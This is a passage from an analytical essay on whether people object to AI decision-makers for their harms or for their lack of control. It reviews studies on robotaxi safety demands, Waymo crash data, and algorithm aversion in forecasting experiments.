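People may also get used to whatever they are given. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* reports a survey in which respondents tended to stay with the type of decision-maker they had first received, especially if it was an algorithm. This suggests that being assigned an algorithm did not cause much resentment, though inertia could also explain it. Respondents were also more likely to choose the algorithm when it cost less or offered a greater benefit than a human (61 per cent) than when the two were equal (43 per cent).

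In a laboratory experiment on redistribution, over 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a person as the decision-maker. Participants judged the algorithm's decisions to be as fair as a person's but were less satisfied with them. Their ratings depended mainly on how much they gained or lost and on their ideas of fairness.

### Why an opt-out can change the harm

Adding an opt-out to a service can change people's outcomes as well as their choices. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi's analysis of the same hiring experiment. Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores on average than those who chose a human, so an employer could treat the choice as information about ability. In Jabarian and Reshidi's model, weaker applicants then do worse than they would if their interviewer were assigned at random.

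A similar problem could arise in a welfare office. If officials were suspicious of claimants who asked for a human, claimants might avoid asking, or might ask and receive closer scrutiny. The opt-out would then give claimants more choice but also increase their expected harm. It could also reduce expected harm if the human were better at spotting unusual circumstances.

An experiment could avoid both problems by holding the consequences of opting out constant. All participants would read that the AI wrongly rejects 100 of every 10,000 valid claims, that human officials make the same number of mistakes and take just as long, and that nobody deciding a claim knows whether the claimant made a request. A random half would also read that any claimant may ask for a human. If that half were less concerned than the other half but expected the same harm, that would be good evidence that choice matters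 in itself.

Studies that add a human to an AI's decision do not meet this standard. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a literature review on AI in hiring, covers two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which job applicants reacted better to an organisation if a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection. Human review gives applicants another chance at the job, so they could welcome it without caring about control or choice.

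*Balancing Automation and Discretion* (2026) describes an experiment that more closely resembled a public service. Forty-three people used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity document and apply for social housing, while a hidden researcher simulated the AI. The AI either decided alone, decided under human supervision or advised a human who decided. The quantitative measures showed no significant differences between the groups, but with only about 14 people in each, the experiment could have detected only very large differences.

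In interviews, participants said they valued human involvement as long as it was more than symbolic. They wanted to explain their circumstances before a decision and get help appealing it afterwards. Both would give them more control, but would also make the right decision more likely.

### Imposition and harm in public controversies

Public controversies involve real systems and much higher stakes than these experiments. Dutch authorities used a biased algorithm to detect childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused thousands of families. The public outcry led the government to resign in 2021.

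Parents who needed the benefit had little say over the algorithm, so their exposure was involuntary. But the algorithm had also done severe harm by the time it became a national scandal, so the outcry can't show how people would have reacted to an equally unavoidable system that made few mistakes. Nor does it show that they objected to the algorithm in particular, since the government might have fallen even if officials had wrongly accused as many families by hand.

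Many of the people who were outraged had never claimed the benefit. They could be angry about an injustice to others without feeling any loss of control over their own lives. For the families, the lack of choice probably made the harm worse, because they couldn't escape a faulty system by going elsewhere.

Opposition to Toronto's planned "smart city" district grew before the system was in operation. The city announced the project in 2017 with a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A network of sensors would collect data, and AI would use it to improve services such as parking, energy use and waste disposal. Residents, activists, academics and journalists objected over privacy, surveillance and social justice, and the project ended after three years of debate.

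The opponents can't have been reacting to damage the system had already done, but they may have been reacting to damage they expected, such as misuse of the data. Surveillance also makes it harder to separate objections to harm from objections to the lack of consent. To someone who values privacy, being recorded without consent is a harm even if nobody ever misuses the recording, so it may be impossible to remove consent without increasing the harm.

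Controversies are a biased sample of AI in public services. Systems that work well rarely make the news, even when people can't refuse them, so imposed systems may look more unpopular than they are. In some experiments, people preferred automated decisions to human ones in traffic control and university admissions, where they have little choice about who decides.

People in some studies favoured automated university admissions, but a backlash forced the British government to abandon an algorithm that replaced students' exam grades during the pandemic. The comparison is imperfect because the studies were hypothetical and the grades were real. Still, students have little choice in either case, so lack of choice alone cannot explain the different reactions.

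## How safe people require self-driving cars to be

A road death is the same harm whoever was driving, so self-driving cars allow an unusually clean comparison of how people judge equal harm from humans and machines. Researchers can give one group a death rate for human drivers and another group the same rate for self-driving cars. The rate can be per kilometre driven or per inhabitant, as long as both groups see the same unit. The harm done by an AI judge or welfare officer has no such natural unit.

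Self-driving and human-driven cars can differ in other ways even when their death rates are equal. Motorists who switch to a self-driving car give up control of the steering. Taxi passengers never had that control, so if people demand more safety from a self-driving car than from a human driver even as taxi passengers, losing control can't be the reason. Average death rates also don't show how deaths cluster. A software fault or cyber-attack could make many self-driving cars crash on the same day, so they might seem more catastrophic even if they killed no more people overall.

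### The acceptable death rate

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China. They randomly assigned 239 participants to judge human-driven cars and 260 to judge self-driving cars. Everyone first read statistics on road deaths and injuries. The self-driving group also read a description of self-driving cars, which said the cars would provide people's daily transport in future.

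Participants then judged a series of death rates, from 1 person in 1,000 a year to 1 in 10 million. For each rate they chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The acceptance rate was the share who chose either of the last two. They also judged rates per kilometre driven, with similar results.

Nobody had to say how many times safer a self-driving car should be. The researchers worked it out by fitting a curve to each group's answers. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, who reanalysed the data, give the curves for deaths as

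human-driven: acceptance = −0.535 − 0.079 ln(r)

self-driving: acceptance = −0.539 − 0.072 ln(r)

where r is the yearly number of deaths per person and ln is the natural logarithm. Setting acceptance to 0.5 and solving for r gives the death rate that half the participants would accept. It is about 2.1 per million people for human-driven cars and 0.5 per million for self-driving cars, so the self-driving cars have to be 4.3 times as safe. The ratio rises from 3.3 at 30 per cent acceptance to 6.4 at 80 per cent. Its average, 4.7, is the basis for the claim that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe.

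That ratio sounds more dramatic than the difference of opinion behind it. According to the curves, at one death per million people, 56 per cent would accept human-driven cars and 46 per cent would accept self-driving ones. A tenfold fall in the death rate raises acceptance by only 17 or 18 percentage points, so closing the ten-point gap takes roughly a fourfold fall. Liu, Wang and Vincent acknowledge that people struggle with very small numbers. If participants barely distinguished 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million, the curves would be too flat and the ratio too large. The survey therefore supports the conclusion that people want self-driving cars to be safer than human-driven ones more strongly than it supports any particular ratio.

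### From 17.4 deaths to 0.05

A press release about the survey, *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), compares these answers with a global road death rate of 17.4 per 100,000. ASIS's *risks of the new ride* takes this to mean 17.4 per 100,000 drivers, but the figure is per 100,000 inhabitants. Roads kill about 1.25 million people a year, and

1,250,000 / 0.000174 ≈ 7.2 billion

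which was roughly the population of the world and far more than its number of drivers.

Liu, Yang and Xu call the risk from self-driving cars "tolerable" if they are four to five times as safe as human-driven cars, and "broadly acceptable" if they are about a hundred times safer than current traffic. Half the participants wanted less risk than that.

| Level | Deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
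| Global rate | 17.4 |
| Tolerable for self-driving cars | 3.5 to 4.4 |
| Half of participants accept human-driven cars | 0.21 |
| Broadly acceptable (a hundredfold improvement) | 0.17 |
| Half of participants accept self-driving cars | 0.05 |

The last figure is about 350 times below the global death rate, but most of that gap is not specific to self-driving cars. Half the participants would accept human-driven cars only at a death rate 83 times below the global one, so the difference between human and machine drivers accounts for a factor of about 4.2. The curves predict that only 15 per cent would accept the global death rate even for human-driven cars.

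In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" human drivers' safety record. The survey participants did not accept that record when asked, though presumably most travel by road every week. Liu, Wang and Vincent suggest that people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they need to get around. If so, what people say they require is a poor guide to which cars they would use.

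### Equally safe taxis

Liu, Wang and Vincent put the same questions to 549 people in South Korea. The ratio for deaths averaged 5.5, a little higher than in China. For injuries it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both. The Chinese figures come from the 2019 survey, so only the Korean figures are new evidence.

They then ran three smaller studies to find out why people accepted self-driving cars less than human drivers. In the first, 292 Chinese students imagined taking a taxi. Half read that it had a human driver and half that it drove itself, but both taxis were described as being as safe as the average human driver. The students rated from 1 to 10 how much fear they would feel, how much dread they would feel, how much they trusted the driving, and how acceptable the trip's risks were. The second study repeated this with 273 Korean students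 and also asked how willing they were to take the ride. In the third, 120 other Koreans judged a self-driving taxi described as five times as safe as the average driver.

| Average rating | China, human driver | China, self-driving | Korea, human driver | Korea, self-driving | Korea, self-driving and five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.96 | 6.31 | 3.45 | 6.44 | 5.36 |
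| Trust | 6.38 | 5.37 | 6.19 | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Acceptability of the risk | 5.44 | 4.71 | 4.57 | 4.01 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ride | Not asked | Not asked | 6.12 | 4.64 | 5.58 |

Students felt far more fear and dread about the self-driving taxi, even when the stated safety was equal. The difference was about 1.0 standard deviation in China and 1.4 in Korea, converted from the published statistics. The difference in how acceptable they found the risk was only about 0.3 standard deviations.

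To see whether dread or distrust accounted for the lower acceptance, the researchers used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the parts that run through other measured variables. The part that runs through trust is

(effect of the self-driving car on trust) × (effect of trust on acceptance)

with the second term estimated while dread and the type of driver stay fixed. In China this was −1.00 × 0.47, or about −0.5 points, out of a total drop of 0.73. The part running through dread was 0.23 points in the wrong direction, and it was not statistically significant. The Korean results were similar, with a significant −0.22 through trust and a negligible −0.09 through dread.

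The Korean students were 1.48 points less willing to take the self-driving taxi. Dread accounted for 1.19 points of that and distrust for 0.39. (These add up to more than 1.48 because the remaining effect was slightly positive.) Dread seems to matter a lot when people decide whether to ride, but very little when they judge whether the car's risk is acceptable.

This counts against the idea that people set stricter safety standards for machines because they dread them more. The students did dread the machine more, but those who felt the most dread were hardly stricter about the risk. Distrust predicted strictness better, and distrusting a car's driving is close to expecting it to crash. A student who doubted that the self-driving taxi was as safe as described would have given it a low trust rating and reasonably found the ride less acceptable. The studies did not ask how likely the students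 thought a crash was, so doubts about the taxi's safety fit the acceptance results at least as well as a dislike of losing control does.

Dread could still be a cause. Students who felt more dread also tended to trust the car less, and if dread caused the distrust, some of its effect would have been attributed to trust in the analysis. The question about acceptability may also have confused people, since in China their answers to it were almost uncorrelated with dread (−0.10).

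The taxi described as having a fifth as many accidents as a human driver is better evidence that dread depends on more than expected harm. Students trusted it about as much as the human driver, found its risk just as acceptable, and were not significantly less willing to ride in it, but they reported considerably more fear and dread. They may have doubted the accident figure, but that is hard to reconcile with their trust ratings.

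The reason may be novelty rather than loss of control. Self-driving taxis were new to the students, and a passenger doesn't steer either kind of taxi. But she can ask a human driver to slow down, and the students read that the self-driving taxi had no steering wheel or pedals and that riders could not intervene. No version of the experiment gave the self-driving taxi a stop button, which would have been a simple way to separate the effect of control from that of novelty.

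The last study also doesn't show that people need a fivefold improvement. It didn't test smaller improvements, so a twofold one might have been enough. The researchers took the human-driver ratings from the previous study, whose participants were older and more likely to have a driving licence.

### People who think they drive well

Someone who thinks she drives much better than average has a good reason to reject a car that is only slightly better than average. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested how far this explains the high demands. In a representative survey, 1,745 Americans said how many accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 per cent. A driver who avoids a share s of accidents is

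1 / (1 − s)

times as safe as average, so the typical respondent claimed to be about three times as safe as the average driver. To such a person, a car twice as safe as average is a step down.

Respondents also stated the minimum safety they would require to ride with a ride-hailing service such as Uber. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10 per cent of accidents. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety, as we would expect if they were comparing the car with themselves. To that extent, high safety demands come from a mistaken estimate of harm rather than an objection to giving up control.

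But overconfidence doesn't explain why people demand more from machines than from other people. In a later experiment with 1,925 online workers, Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people overrate their own abilities, including their driving. Those who read this placed themselves at the 61st percentile of drivers on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less safety from a human ride-hailing driver, but not significantly less from a self-driving car. Overall, people wanted the human driver to be safer than 68 per cent of drivers and the self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent.

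The passenger does not steer in either ride, so giving up the wheel cannot explain the 11-point difference. Shariff and colleagues connect the difference to algorithm aversion, citing a review that found people trust an algorithm less when they feel they have less control over its decisions. They did not vary or measure control themselves.

They also discuss betrayal aversion, an especially strong reaction to harm from something that was supposed to protect people. In an earlier study by Koehler and Gershoff, people preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of failing over one with a 1 per cent chance of failing and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm. Companies promote self-driving cars as a safety measure, so a death caused by one might feel like a betrayal. People would then be reacting to more than the expected harm, for a reason that has little to do with control.

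### Passengers and pedestrians

Passengers choose to ride in a self-driving car, but pedestrians have to share the street with it. If Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks applies here, pedestrians should object more. Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018), in *Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 916 British adults to rate the risk to their own life or health as a passenger and as a pedestrian, from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

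| Role | Human-driven | Self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| Driver of a car | 2.98 | Not applicable |
| Passenger in a car | 2.90 | 3.18 |
| Pedestrian near cars | 3.52 | 3.20 |
| Passenger on a train | 1.71 | 1.72 |

As passengers, people thought the self-driving car was riskier than the human-driven one, but as pedestrians they thought it was safer. Pedestrians are more exposed than passengers in any traffic, and with human drivers people rated the risk 0.62 points higher as pedestrians than as passengers. With self-driving cars, this difference almost disappeared. Being a bystander therefore did not make self-driving cars seem especially dangerous, and if anything it made people think about how badly humans drive.

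This survey also offers little evidence that lack of control makes travel seem riskier. People thought driving a car themselves was about as risky as being driven by someone else, and they saw no difference in risk between trains with and without drivers. Familiarity may explain the train result, since driverless trains have run in London for decades, but trains also have their own tracks and rarely meet pedestrians. One participant objected to "being in a vehicle that I am not in control of" because they distrusted others' "instincts or experience", so their objection to losing control was a worry about harm.

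The survey question defined risk as the potential for a harmful accident, so it can't show whether pedestrians resent having no choice. Someone can think self-driving cars are safer and still believe that a company should have asked before testing them on her street. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that Jackie Fielder, a member of San Francisco's governing board, urged California to let residents vote on whether such cars may operate in their communities. Her proposal would give residents control over a risk imposed on them, but it followed incidents in which robotaxis had killed animals, so it was also a response to harm.

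A Canadian experiment came closer to an equal-harm comparison for pedestrians. Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy bias*, showed 1,133 people eight short videos of pedestrians at crossings without traffic lights. People drove all the cars, but for each participant the researchers labelled a random half of the videos as showing self-driving cars. Participants rated the pedestrian's comfort and safety on scales from −10 to 10.

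The self-driving label lowered average ratings by 0.45 points for comfort and 0.20 for safety. To offset the label, a car would have to leave the pedestrian an extra 0.4 seconds for an equal comfort rating and 0.1 seconds for an equal safety rating. These effects are tiny, but the larger effect on comfort hints at some unease beyond the perceived risk of injury. The participants were rating strangers' crossings on a screen, though, and might be more uneasy crossing the road themselves.

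Opinions seemed to vary widely. Gill and colleagues classed 41 per cent of people as biased against self-driving cars and 34 per cent as biased in favour, and calculated that satisfying 85 per cent of the population would take 3.7 extra seconds. Each person rated only four videos of each kind, so some of this spread is probably noise.

### The crash record

Robotaxis now have a long enough record to compare with these demands. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. Companies must report many minor collisions that ordinary drivers would not, so the researchers read the description of each incident and counted only the incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

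In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS, the American insurance industry's road safety institute, reports that its study found 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The crash rate was 68 per cent lower than for human drivers, ranging from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix to 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there was little data. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

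Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). It also reported 95 per cent fewer serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). The gap is wider still for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026), so the British pedestrians who expected self-driving cars to be safer for them seem to have been right.

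The formula 1 / (1 − s) converts these percentages into ratios comparable with those that people demanded in South Korea and China.

| Harm | Times as safe, demanded (South Korea, China) | Times as safe, recorded (Waymo, US) |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.1 (all police-reportable crashes) |
| Injury | 4.0, 2.4 | 5.3 (IIHS), 5.6 (Waymo) |
| Death | 5.5, 4.7 | Too early to tell |

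Waymo already exceeds what the participants asked for on injuries. Deaths are harder to assess because fatal crashes are so rare that reliable comparisons may need billions of miles of driving, according to research that Shariff and colleagues cite. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their data. The participants also lived in different countries from the people who now share streets with the cars, so the table shows only that the demands are achievable.

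### Whether experience softens the demands

People in places that have robotaxis, or will soon get them, remain cautious despite this record. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, conducted from February to May 2026. Only 5 per cent had recently used a driverless ride-hailing service, and most doubted that such services were safe. If they doubted the safety record, they were wary because they expected more harm than it shows, rather than because of a concern other than harm.

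Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies, according to a June survey reported in *Poll* (Ardary, 2026). People in Toronto would let Waymo test its cars only if a human driver stayed behind the wheel, according to *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026). This condition would give control to a company employee rather than to the residents, who presumably want a driver there because the driver could prevent a crash.

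Londoners' answers fit the claim about control a little better. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars but tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Their discomfort could still reflect expected harm, because they might think that will take a long time.

Broderick (2026) reports in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that Americans may be warming to self-driving cars, though many are not ready to hand over the driving completely. Waymo's driverless mileage in Los Angeles rose from 0.14 million miles in 2023 to 5.03 million in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues. This reflects growing use, but also how many cars the company puts on the road, and some of the miles were driven without passengers.

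YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that in 2026 Americans became more willing to consider using Waymo while their general impression of it got worse. The Korean students show how this can happen. They were nearly as willing to ride in the self-driving taxi that was five times safer as to ride with a human driver, but they still dreaded the self-driving taxi more. People may start using robotaxis because they are convenient or safe enough, without coming to like them.

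Fear of self-driving cars can rise quickly after an accident. Shariff and colleagues cite polls by the American Automobile Association in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018, after one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian. People may have taken the death as a warning of more to come, as they did with the hypothetical accidents that Slovic and colleagues studied. A similar crash today might have less effect, because people could weigh it against the hundreds of millions of miles that self-driving cars have now driven.

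None of these surveys shows that riding in a self-driving car lowers the level of safety people require. Riders choose to ride, so they were probably less worried to begin with. Researchers could test this by offering free robotaxi rides to a random half of a group of volunteers, then asking all the volunteers to estimate the likelihood of a crash and answer the questions that Liu, Yang and Xu used in Tianjin. They would need a separate test for pedestrians, who only encounter the cars on the street.

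## Algorithm aversion and the wish to keep some control

Shariff and colleagues linked algorithm aversion to the strict safety demands on self-driving cars, but the best-known experiments on it concern forecasting. Researchers can score people and algorithms on the same forecasts and pay participants for accuracy, so participants who rely on the wrong forecaster only get a smaller bonus. Researchers can also vary how much control participants have over a forecast with little effect on its accuracy, which is difficult to do with a car or a welfare office.

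### Abandoning the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with 2,367 people. In three of them, participants played a business school's admissions officer. They read real past applicants' details, including test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful each had been compared with classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcome from the same information. In the other two, participants and a model ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers.

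In four of the experiments, participants were randomly assigned to see the model's predictions next to the correct answers, to see how well a human did, to see both, or to see neither. The human was usually the participant, who made predictions and learned how far off they were. In the remaining experiment, everyone saw both. All participants then chose whether the model's next predictions or the human's would determine their bonus. In the first experiment, they could earn $1 for each of ten predictions that came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

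The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. Human predictions contained 15 to 29 per cent more error in the admissions task and 90 to 97 per cent more in the airline task. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the people who saw both forecasters, 83 per cent saw the model beat the human, and even they generally chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform.

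Seeing mistakes lowered people's confidence in the model more than their confidence in themselves. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.04 among people who had seen neither forecaster perform and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model. People's confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 in the first group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own errors, which were larger than the model's. This second difference was not statistically significant.

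A dislike of giving up control can't explain this pattern, because someone who bets on the model gives up the same control whether or not they have watched it first. Watching changed how good they thought the model was. In one experiment, participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so they had no control either way, and seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from judging the algorithm's ability harshly, which fits the rival reading.

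Expected accuracy does not fully explain the preference for the human. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. Participants also thought humans were better at learning from mistakes, but that was no reason to bet on the human here, because nobody received feedback during the paid predictions. Confidence was measured on a five-point scale, which may be too coarse to pick up small differences, so the size of the remaining preference is uncertain.

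Participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. This suggests that people may be particularly unwilling to let a model replace their own judgement, although Dietvorst and colleagues caution that the comparison is between separate experiments.

### Permission to adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's next paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), tested this unwillingness more directly. In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could get help from a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

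Anyone with an average error of 5 percentiles or less earned a $5 bonus. The bonus fell by $1 for each further 5 percentiles of error, and anyone off by more than 25 earned nothing. Someone who relied entirely on a model with an average error of 17.5 percentiles would therefore earn $2.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups:

- One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own.
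- A second group had the same choice, except that anyone who chose the model could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.
- In a third group, anyone who chose the model could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount.
- The last group saw every forecast and could use it as much or as little as they liked, so they had no choice to make beforehand.

Only 32 per cent of the first group, which could not make changes, chose the model, compared with 76 per cent of the second and 73 per cent of the third, which could. The second and third groups also forecast more accurately and earned more, because fewer people in them relied on their own poor guesses.

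A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much adjustment people needed. It used the same task with bonuses a tenth as large. One group again could not change the model's forecasts, and the other groups could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. The table also includes two later comparisons.

| Experiment | Permitted change | Accepted fixed forecasts | Accepted adjustable forecasts |
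|---|---|---|---|
| First, laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles each | 32% | 76% |
| First, laboratory | Any change to 10 of 20 | 32% | 73% |
| Second, online | Up to 10 percentiles each | 47% | 71% |
| Second, online | Up to 5 percentiles each | 47% | 71% |
| Second, online | Up to 2 percentiles each | 47% | 68% |
| Supplementary, algorithm's forecasts | Up to 5 percentiles each | 46% | 69% |
| Supplementary, another person's forecasts | Up to 5 percentiles each | 21% | 41% |
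| Bohlen and colleagues, bike rentals | Up to 50 bikes each | 51.1% | 73.9% |

Cutting the permitted change from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference. People who could move forecasts by up to 2 percentiles moved them by only 1.3 on average, and those who could move them by up to 10 moved them by only 5.

### What two percentiles are worth

The right to move a forecast by 2 percentiles is worth almost nothing in money. It can change the error on any one student by at most 2, so if the model's average error is 17.5, the adjusted average must lie between

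17.5 − 2 = 15.5 and 17.5 + 2 = 19.5

Participants earned the same 20 cents for any average error between 15 and 20. The model might have done somewhat better or worse on a particular set of students, so the adjustments could have changed some participants' pay by 10 cents. Having control made hardly any difference for most people, but offering it still raised acceptance of the model by 21 percentage points.

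This is some of the best evidence that people value control for more than its effect on the outcome. A limit of 2 percentiles does little to prevent large errors, since a forecast that is off by 30 will still be off by at least 28. The result is therefore hard to explain as a worry about harm, although Dietvorst and colleagues had reasoned that people might reject algorithms because they can't tolerate inevitable mistakes and would want to step in when a forecast looked wrong. The researchers also found no notable differences between the groups in how accurate they thought the model was or how confident they were in it, so a higher opinion of the model doesn't explain why those who could adjust it chose it.

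Participants may have preferred the adjustable model for reasons other than a wish for control. They probably did not work out how much the adjustments would help, and may have vaguely assumed that being able to make changes was useful. The option they read also said they could adjust forecasts "if need be", which suggests that adjustments might be needed. Anyone who chose the fixed model still had to type in 20 forecasts of their own that would not count, so participants might have preferred the adjustable model just to make the next quarter of an hour less pointless.

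### Having to use the model

In those experiments, people could always reject the model. A third experiment, with 818 people online, removed that option for the first ten forecasts. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely.

Before learning their results, people who could not adjust the forecasts were clearly less satisfied with the method than the others, but not significantly less confident that it had performed well. The unchanged forecasts were in fact about as accurate as those with limited adjustments and significantly more accurate than those that people adjusted freely. So people disliked having no say even when they expected roughly the same accuracy and lost none.

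This is closer to an imposed AI system than anything else in this line of research, and it supports the claim about control. But being less satisfied is much milder than being afraid. The people with no say only looked at the model's forecasts, while the others had something to do, so boredom may again explain part of the difference.

Everyone then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30 per cent chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. The people who had been able to make adjustments also rated the model as more accurate relative to themselves. Having some control may therefore make people think better of an algorithm. If so, control affects their choices partly by raising the accuracy they expect from it. However, the people without control had not made any forecasts, so they had not yet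 found out how bad their own were.

### The same wish with a human forecaster

People may want to adjust forecasts whether an algorithm or a person makes them. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered 2,014 people forecasts from either an algorithm or a previous participant, and told them the forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised acceptance from 46 to 69 per cent for the algorithm's forecasts and from 21 to 41 per cent for the previous participant's.

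The two increases are even more alike than they look. If a share p of people accept the forecasts, the odds of acceptance are p / (1 − p), which gives

algorithm: 0.46 / 0.54 ≈ 0.85, rising to 0.69 / 0.31 ≈ 2.23

person: 0.21 / 0.79 ≈ 0.27, rising to 0.41 / 0.59 ≈ 0.69

Both odds rise by a factor of about 2.6, so people wanted control over another person's forecasts just as much as over a machine's.

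Participants were also less willing to rely on a stranger than on an algorithm. When they could not adjust the forecasts, 79 per cent kept their own judgement instead of taking a stranger's, while 54 per cent kept it instead of taking the algorithm's. Apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore often be a reluctance to give up one's own judgement to anyone.

Someone who resents having no say over a computer's decision may resent having no say over an official's decision for the same reason. The British experiment on AI in tax, welfare and bail could not show whether such resentment is specific to AI, because it had no matching warnings about human officials.

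### Control and explanation

If people distrust an algorithm because they can't see how it works, an explanation might reassure them as much as control does. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and control in a preregistered experiment with 280 people. Participants used six facts about the weather and the time to predict how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, and could earn up to £5 for accuracy. Average demand was 190 bikes, and participants knew that the algorithm's predictions were off by 80 on average.

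The model predicted demand by adding up a separate contribution from each fact:

predicted rentals = constant + f₁(temperature) + f₂(wind speed) + … + f₆(time of day)

This structure makes the model easy to explain, because a simple graph can show how each fact affects the prediction. Half the participants saw these graphs. Separately, the researchers varied whether participants could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, freely or not at all. The 100 people who could adjust freely did not have to choose whether to use the model, so the results on choice come from the other 180.

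Of the people offered the adjustable model, 73.9 per cent chose it, compared with 51.1 per cent of those offered the fixed one, a similar increase to the one in the second American experiment. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference. Among those who saw the graphs, 63.9 per cent chose the model, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who did not see them.

Bohlen and colleagues conclude that a tangible sense of control may matter more than seeing a model's inner workings, but their data only suggest this and do not establish it. The 3.7-point difference between the 97 people who saw the graphs and the 83 who didn't has a margin of error of about 14 points, so explanation could have an effect nearly as large as the one they found for control. They also did not check whether participants studied the graphs, which appeared before people knew they would decide whether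 to use the model.

Other research on explanation is mixed. Bohlen et al. describe two studies. In one, by Yeomans et al., people who understood how an algorithm reached its results were less averse to it. In the other, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., people were not necessarily more likely to follow a simple, transparent model than a complex, opaque one.

The replication provides weaker evidence that people value control for its own sake than the American experiments do, because 50 bikes is a large adjustment for a model that is typically off by 80. Some participants also used the model's predictions well. Of the 68 people who forecast more accurately than the model, 67 had been able to see its predictions. Adjusting the model was therefore quite a sensible way to try to earn more.

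### When people prefer the algorithm

People sometimes accept an algorithm without an option to adjust it. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people followed advice on numerical estimates and forecasts more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which fits the reluctance to give up one's own judgement.

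In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin and colleagues tried to explain why some studies find aversion and others appreciation. Their meta-analysis combined 442 effects from 163 studies and 82,078 people. Coders rated whether people would see AI as more capable than humans at each task, and whether the task called for personal treatment.

People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when it seemed more capable than humans and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. In all other cases they preferred humans (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives examples. People tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales. They are reluctant to rely on it to diagnose skin cancer or recommend films because they want those tasks tailored to them, even though AI is at least as good as people at both.

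The supplement to Qin and colleagues' paper breaks down the results by the four combinations of the two ratings, excluding eight extreme results.

| Task | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

For impersonal tasks, whether people preferred AI or humans depended on which seemed more capable, as we would expect if they cared about results. But when people wanted personal treatment, they preferred humans by 0.43 standard deviations even for tasks at which AI seemed more capable, although that estimate is based on only 27 effects.

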